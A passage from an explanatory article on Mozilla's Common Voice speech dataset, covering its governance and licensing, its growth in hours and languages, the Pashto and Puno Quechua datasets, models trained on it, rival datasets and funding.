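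Common Voice is better described as community-built than community-governed, because volunteers can't overrule Mozilla. When Mozilla restructured in 2020, the Common Voice team told volunteers in *Mozilla Org Wide Updates* that the platform and dataset would be "evolving" in response. The team also announced the move to the Data Collective as a decision already made, though Mozilla invited questions at open office hours.

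Licensing is the clearest test of who controls donated speech data. The Common Voice team said in *Exciting news! Mozilla Data Collective* that it would offer language communities more choice, including the Nwulite Obodo licence, which the Institute of African Digital Humanities uses for its Bamun recordings, and licences that require credit. In April 2026, the Common Voice datasets on Mozilla Data Collective's home page, including English and Pashto, were still in the public domain under CC0. A community that wants other terms can record new speech and publish it separately on Mozilla Data Collective, but the clips it has already given to Common Voice stay in the public domain.

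## Language coverage, use and funding

Common Voice's first multilingual release, in February 2019, had 1,368 hours of speech in 19 languages. By December 2025 the collection had 28 times as many hours and 15 times as many languages. The table's figures come from Mozilla Common Voice release notes and announcements, except the version 22 total, which comes from *Quechua Speech Datasets in Common Voice* (Huaman, Huaman and colleagues, 2025).

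| Version | Date | Hours | Validated hours | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2019 | 1,368 | 1,096 | 19 |
| 4 | January 2020 | 4,257 | 3,401 | 40 |
| 6.1 | December 2020 | 9,283 | 7,335 | 60 |
| 9 | April 2022 | 20,217 | 14,973 | 93 |
| 14 | June 2023 | 28,117 | 18,651 | 112 |
| 22 | June 2025 | 33,815 | 22,640 | 137 |
| 23 | September 2025 | 35,921 | 24,600 | 286 |
| 24 | December 2025 | 38,932 | 25,886 | 289 |

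Version 26 added another 598 hours in June 2026, along with scripted datasets in Abaza, Khakas, Khmer and Afaan Oromo, though Common Voice gave no new total. In its *Data inclusion cut-off* notice, Common Voice told contributors to expect the next release in September.

The collection grew by about 680 hours a month between December 2020 and April 2022, but by only about 240 a month between June 2023 and June 2025. Growth picked up again in late 2025, largely because of Pashto, which supplied about 2,622 of the 3,011 hours that version 24 added. The share of hours that volunteers had validated fell from 80% in version 1 to 66% in version 24.

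Contributor totals are harder to follow. Mozilla's *Sharing our Common Voices* reported more than 42,000 contributors in 2019, and Neowin reported over 182,000 unique voices in 2021. The Mozilla Foundation gave a figure of 750,000 for 2025, but SiliconANGLE reported "more than a half-million" in June 2026.

Those last two figures probably count different things, so both can be true. Each dataset counts speaker IDs. This leaves out people who only check clips or write sentences, and counts twice anyone who records in both Catalan and Spanish. The English, Catalan, Spanish, French and German datasets of March 2026 have 205,000 speaker IDs between them. The other languages would need 545,000 to bring the total to 750,000, which seems unlikely when Pashto, one of the largest, has 6,654. The higher figure may therefore include people who helped without recording anything.

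### Why the number of languages doubled

Common Voice grew from 137 to 286 languages between June and September 2025 by adding many small datasets. The collection grew by only 2,106 hours, so the new languages averaged at most about 14 hours each.

Common Voice's language count partly reflects how it divides languages. Huaman and colleagues counted 17 Quechua languages on the platform, each with its own code, whereas Peru's government groups the country's varieties into four. Separate datasets make technical sense, because even the word for "a lot" differs between neighbouring varieties. But counting this way produces a much higher total than treating Quechua as a single language.

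Some of the new datasets probably came from an organised campaign. In the version 23 list from Mozilla Data Collective, the files for Adamawa Fulfulde and Aja, a language of Benin, are each about 250 MB, and the file for Ambo-Pasco Quechua is 190 MB. Based on other Common Voice datasets, each file probably holds between 7 and 13 hours of speech. Communities in West Africa and Peru are unlikely to have recorded such similar amounts by chance, although three files are weak evidence.

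### How unevenly the hours are spread

Version 24 had an average of 135 hours per language, but few languages are near the average. These are some of the largest and smallest datasets in Common Voice's March 2026 release, with Pashto's figures from December 2025:

| Language | Hours | Validated hours | Share validated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan | 3,891 | 3,360 | 86% |
| English | 3,766 | 2,752 | 73% |
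| Pashto | 2,769 | 976 | 35% |
| Spanish | 2,275 | 593 | 26% |
| German | 1,486 | 1,389 | 93% |
| French | 1,210 | 1,096 | 91% |
| Meadow Mari | 301 | 281 | 93% |
| Marathi | 28 | 19 | 68% |
| Romansh Vallader | 4.3 | 2.5 | 57% |

The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much data it has. Marathi has more than 80 million speakers in India, but only 105 of them had contributed recordings. Meadow Mari, from the Volga region of Russia, has a few hundred thousand speakers but ten times as many recorded hours as Marathi. Zulu has over 12 million native speakers, but Mozilla Data Collective lists its version 24 file at 7.57 MB, which works out at roughly 20 minutes of speech.

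Organised campaigns seem to matter more. Catalan overtook English with the help of AINA, a government-backed Catalan language technology project that campaigned for recordings. A partnership with the volunteer group Bengali.AI collected 2,000 hours of Bengali, according to Wikipedia's article on Common Voice.

Communities that adapt an existing recogniser may aim for as little as 20 hours, but Zulu has only 20 minutes. In April 2022, 27 of 93 languages had at least 100 hours, according to Mozilla's *Common Voice dataset tops 20,000 hours* (2022).

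### Pashto: fast growth from few voices

More than 60 million people speak Pashto, mainly in Afghanistan and Pakistan, but its first Common Voice release in June 2023 had 1.49 hours of recordings from five speakers. Rahman and ur Rehman (2026), who helped build the dataset, describe the early work in *Pashto Common Voice*. Volunteers translated more than 1,200 pieces of website text and extracted about 27,000 sentences from Pashto Wikipedia, but only about 5,000 of those sentences passed review. Arabic and Persian keyboards lack the letters for eight Pashto consonants, so people often type a lookalike or leave the letter out. A wrong letter can lead a reader to mispronounce the word.

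None of this attracted many speakers. By March 2024 there were still only nine, with 2.1 hours of speech between them. Then an organiser arranged interviews with two journalists at VOA Pashto, the Pashto service of the US-funded broadcaster Voice of America. The June release had 971 speakers and 76 hours. Rahman and ur Rehman credit the broadcasts, since the platform hadn't changed.

By September 2025 the dataset had levelled off at 147 hours, and they concluded that it needed another effort to expand it. The next release had 2,768.7 hours. Jahani, Dawodi and Baktash (2026) examined that release in *From Scarcity to Scale* and found three weaknesses.

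The first is validation. Volunteers had validated 975.89 hours, or 35.2%, and nearly 1.6 million clips still lacked enough votes. At about four seconds a clip and two votes each, reviewing them would take around 3,600 hours of listening.

A small group of people also recorded most of the validated speech. Jahani and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone contributes equally and close to 1 if one person contributes nearly everything. For Pashto it was 0.941, the same as if 393 of the 6,654 speakers had recorded equal shares of the validated clips and the rest had recorded none. A recogniser trained on these clips would therefore be trained on plenty of Pashto speech from relatively few voices.

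Speakers gave their gender as female for 57.8% of clips and male for just 0.26%, and left the other 42% unlabelled. The researchers listened to 300 of the unlabelled clips and thought many sounded male. In the previous release, 98% of speakers had given no gender and the dataset had only 107,781 clips, so nearly all of the 1.39 million female-labelled clips must have been added in the surge. Given how concentrated the recording was, a few prolific contributors could account for most of them. Developers can't use these labels to compare accuracy for men and women with much confidence.

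### Puno Quechua: a small community starting out

Puno Quechua shows how much work a small dataset takes. About 474,000 people speak it, mostly in the Puno region of Peru. To add it to Common Voice, Huaman and colleagues translated 466 of the site's 1,793 pieces of text and collected 2,065 sentences. They then recorded 12 hours of speech from 14 speakers, and volunteers validated 77% of the clips.

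Each speaker therefore recorded about 51 minutes on average. That is a lot per person, but 14 speakers are very few for testing a speech recogniser. Since no speaker can be in more than one set, using ten for training leaves four for the development and test sets, or two each if split evenly. A good score on two voices would be weak evidence of how well the software handles other speakers.

Expensive internet access and limited digital skills kept more people from taking part. The team wants to record offline, lend people devices and run local workshops, all of which cost money. For spontaneous speech, they wrote 40 questions about farming and food, partly because speakers are less likely to switch into Spanish on those subjects. They also want to make sure speakers understand what CC0 permits, and to explore licences that give communities more say or a share of the benefits.

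### What developers have built

Ardila and colleagues, from Common Voice's own team, ran the first test of whether small datasets could be useful. They took a DeepSpeech model trained on English and copied some of its six layers into new models for 12 other languages. They started the remaining layers from scratch and trained each model in full on its new language. Copying four layers worked best, cutting the share of wrong characters by an average of 5.99 percentage points.

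Languages with little data improved most. The error rate for Chuvash, which had only 1,023 training clips, fell from 48.1% to 27.2%. The rate for Slovenian, which had 728 clips from three speakers, fell from 23.4% to 15.4%. German, with 65,745 clips, didn't improve. These recognisers were poor, and some test sets were tiny (77 clips for Chuvash), but for most of the 12 languages nobody had published results for this kind of system before.

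Developers now start from much stronger models. Rahman and ur Rehman used a MacBook Pro to train Whisper Base, one of the smaller versions of OpenAI's speech recogniser, on Pashto clips from Common Voice. The trained model got 13.4% of words wrong on Common Voice's Pashto test set. OpenAI had reported 99% for Whisper Base before this training, but on a different test, so the exact improvement is unknown. Other researchers measured 47.3% for the same model on natural Pashto speech, which is harder than sentences read aloud. The paper lists 4,693 training clips for both version 20 of the dataset, which Rahman and ur Rehman used, and the larger version 23, so the exact amount of training speech is unclear.

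Even with those doubts, a data commons needs results like this. Two people could build a Pashto speech recogniser on a laptop because Common Voice supplied the recordings and OpenAI supplied a model to adapt. In Rwanda, the start-up Digital Umuganda used Common Voice's Kinyarwanda recordings to help build a voice version of Mbaza, a chatbot that gave information about Covid-19.

Large companies use the data too. Meta trained XLS-R, a 2021 speech model covering 128 languages, on about 436,000 hours of audio. Common Voice supplied around 7,000 of those hours, which is under 2%, but they covered 60 languages. Meta released the model for others to adapt, so small developers also benefited. Mozilla Data Collective has since tried to encourage work on unscripted speech with a competition for speech recognisers, announced in *Shared Task* (Robert P, Mozilla Foundation, 2025).

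MIT Technology Review reported that downloads of Common Voice rose 130-fold, from 38,500 in 2020 to 5 million in 2024. The number of users could have grown much less. Each language is a separate file, and Common Voice made four releases in 2024, so someone who downloaded every language in every release would have made about 500 downloads. Ten thousand such people could account for all 5 million. Automated training jobs may also download the same file repeatedly. Download counts also don't distinguish between products in daily use and abandoned student projects.

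### Comparison with other speech data

When Common Voice began, few organisations offered free speech data in neglected languages, but more do now. In November 2025, Meta released Omnilingual ASR, a set of models that transcribe more than 1,600 languages, along with recordings in about 350 of them. Common Voice was one of Meta's partners. Google's WAXAL, released in February 2026, contains about 1,250 hours of transcribed speech in African languages, and the African institutions that collected the data own it. In *AI for everyone in every language* (2026), Google's James Manyika later described the company's aim as understanding languages "exactly as they are expressed".

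Governments also pay for speech data. IndicVoices, which India's government supported, contained 7,348 hours of speech from 16,237 speakers in 22 Indian languages when it came out in 2024. It is a more obvious source of Marathi speech than Common Voice.

With 25,886 validated hours, Common Voice is still much larger than WAXAL or the first release of IndicVoices, but its main collection consists of short sentences read aloud. Most of IndicVoices is unscripted, as is WAXAL's transcribed speech. Natural conversation is valuable enough that the Linguistic Data Consortium reissued just 38 hours of Mandarin phone calls in September 2026, free to that year's members and for a fee to others. In its *LDC September 2026 Newsletter* (2026), the consortium also reminded companies that they must be members to use almost any of its data commercially.

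These projects weaken Surman's claim that the market won't serve smaller languages, at least where a large company wants to expand or a government will pay. Common Voice is still useful because speakers can start a dataset without waiting for Google or a ministry to choose their language, as speakers of Laz and Alsatian did in time for version 24.

### Who pays for it

Mozilla started Common Voice to collect recordings for DeepSpeech, its speech recogniser. Mozilla cut about 250 jobs in August 2020, and DeepSpeech had its last release that December. Mozilla kept the dataset going, but it no longer had a major speech product of its own to justify the cost.

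Outside funders helped to fill the gap. Neowin reported that Mozilla planned to spend NVIDIA's $1.5 million on hiring staff and reaching new communities. NVIDIA sells chips that developers use to train speech recognisers, so it had a commercial reason to want more speech data available. Also in 2021, the Gates Foundation, the German development agency GIZ and the UK government put $3.4 million into Common Voice's work in East Africa, with a focus on Kiswahili.

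Grants pay for the languages and projects that funders choose, and the results aren't always CC0. For example, GIZ funded a dataset in Dholuo, a major Kenyan language, which came out alongside version 24. Common Voice announced it under the Nwulite Obodo licence, separately from the regular CC0 Dholuo dataset.

The Mozilla Foundation's own budget has also been under pressure, and it cut 30% of its staff in November 2024. Common Voice kept to its schedule and released version 20 the next month, with 566 new hours, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Common Voice 20 is now available*. A project that relies on volunteers can keep growing for a while with fewer staff, but it still needs people to run the servers, fix bugs and answer questions from 289 language communities.

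Mozilla Data Collective's 5% charge on sales could provide new income, but covering a hypothetical budget of $1 million a year would require $20 million in annual data sales. At $2,000 per licence, that is 10,000 sales a year, or about 17 for each of the platform's 600 datasets, many of which are free. The money would also go to the platform rather than to Common Voice, whose own datasets earn nothing. Most of Mozilla's income still comes from search deals in Firefox. Surman wants the group to depend on them less, but the charge is unlikely to make much difference soon.

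The backlog of unvalidated clips would be cheaper to fix. In June 2026 about 25% of scripted audio, or roughly 10,000 hours, still needed validation. Two people would have to listen to each clip, so validating them all would take about 20,000 hours of work. If Mozilla paid listeners $10 an hour, that would cost $200,000, far less than NVIDIA gave in 2021. Even if listeners rejected a seventh of the clips, as they have in English, clearing the backlog would add about 8,600 validated hours, more than the 7,235 that volunteers added between June 2023 and December 2025.
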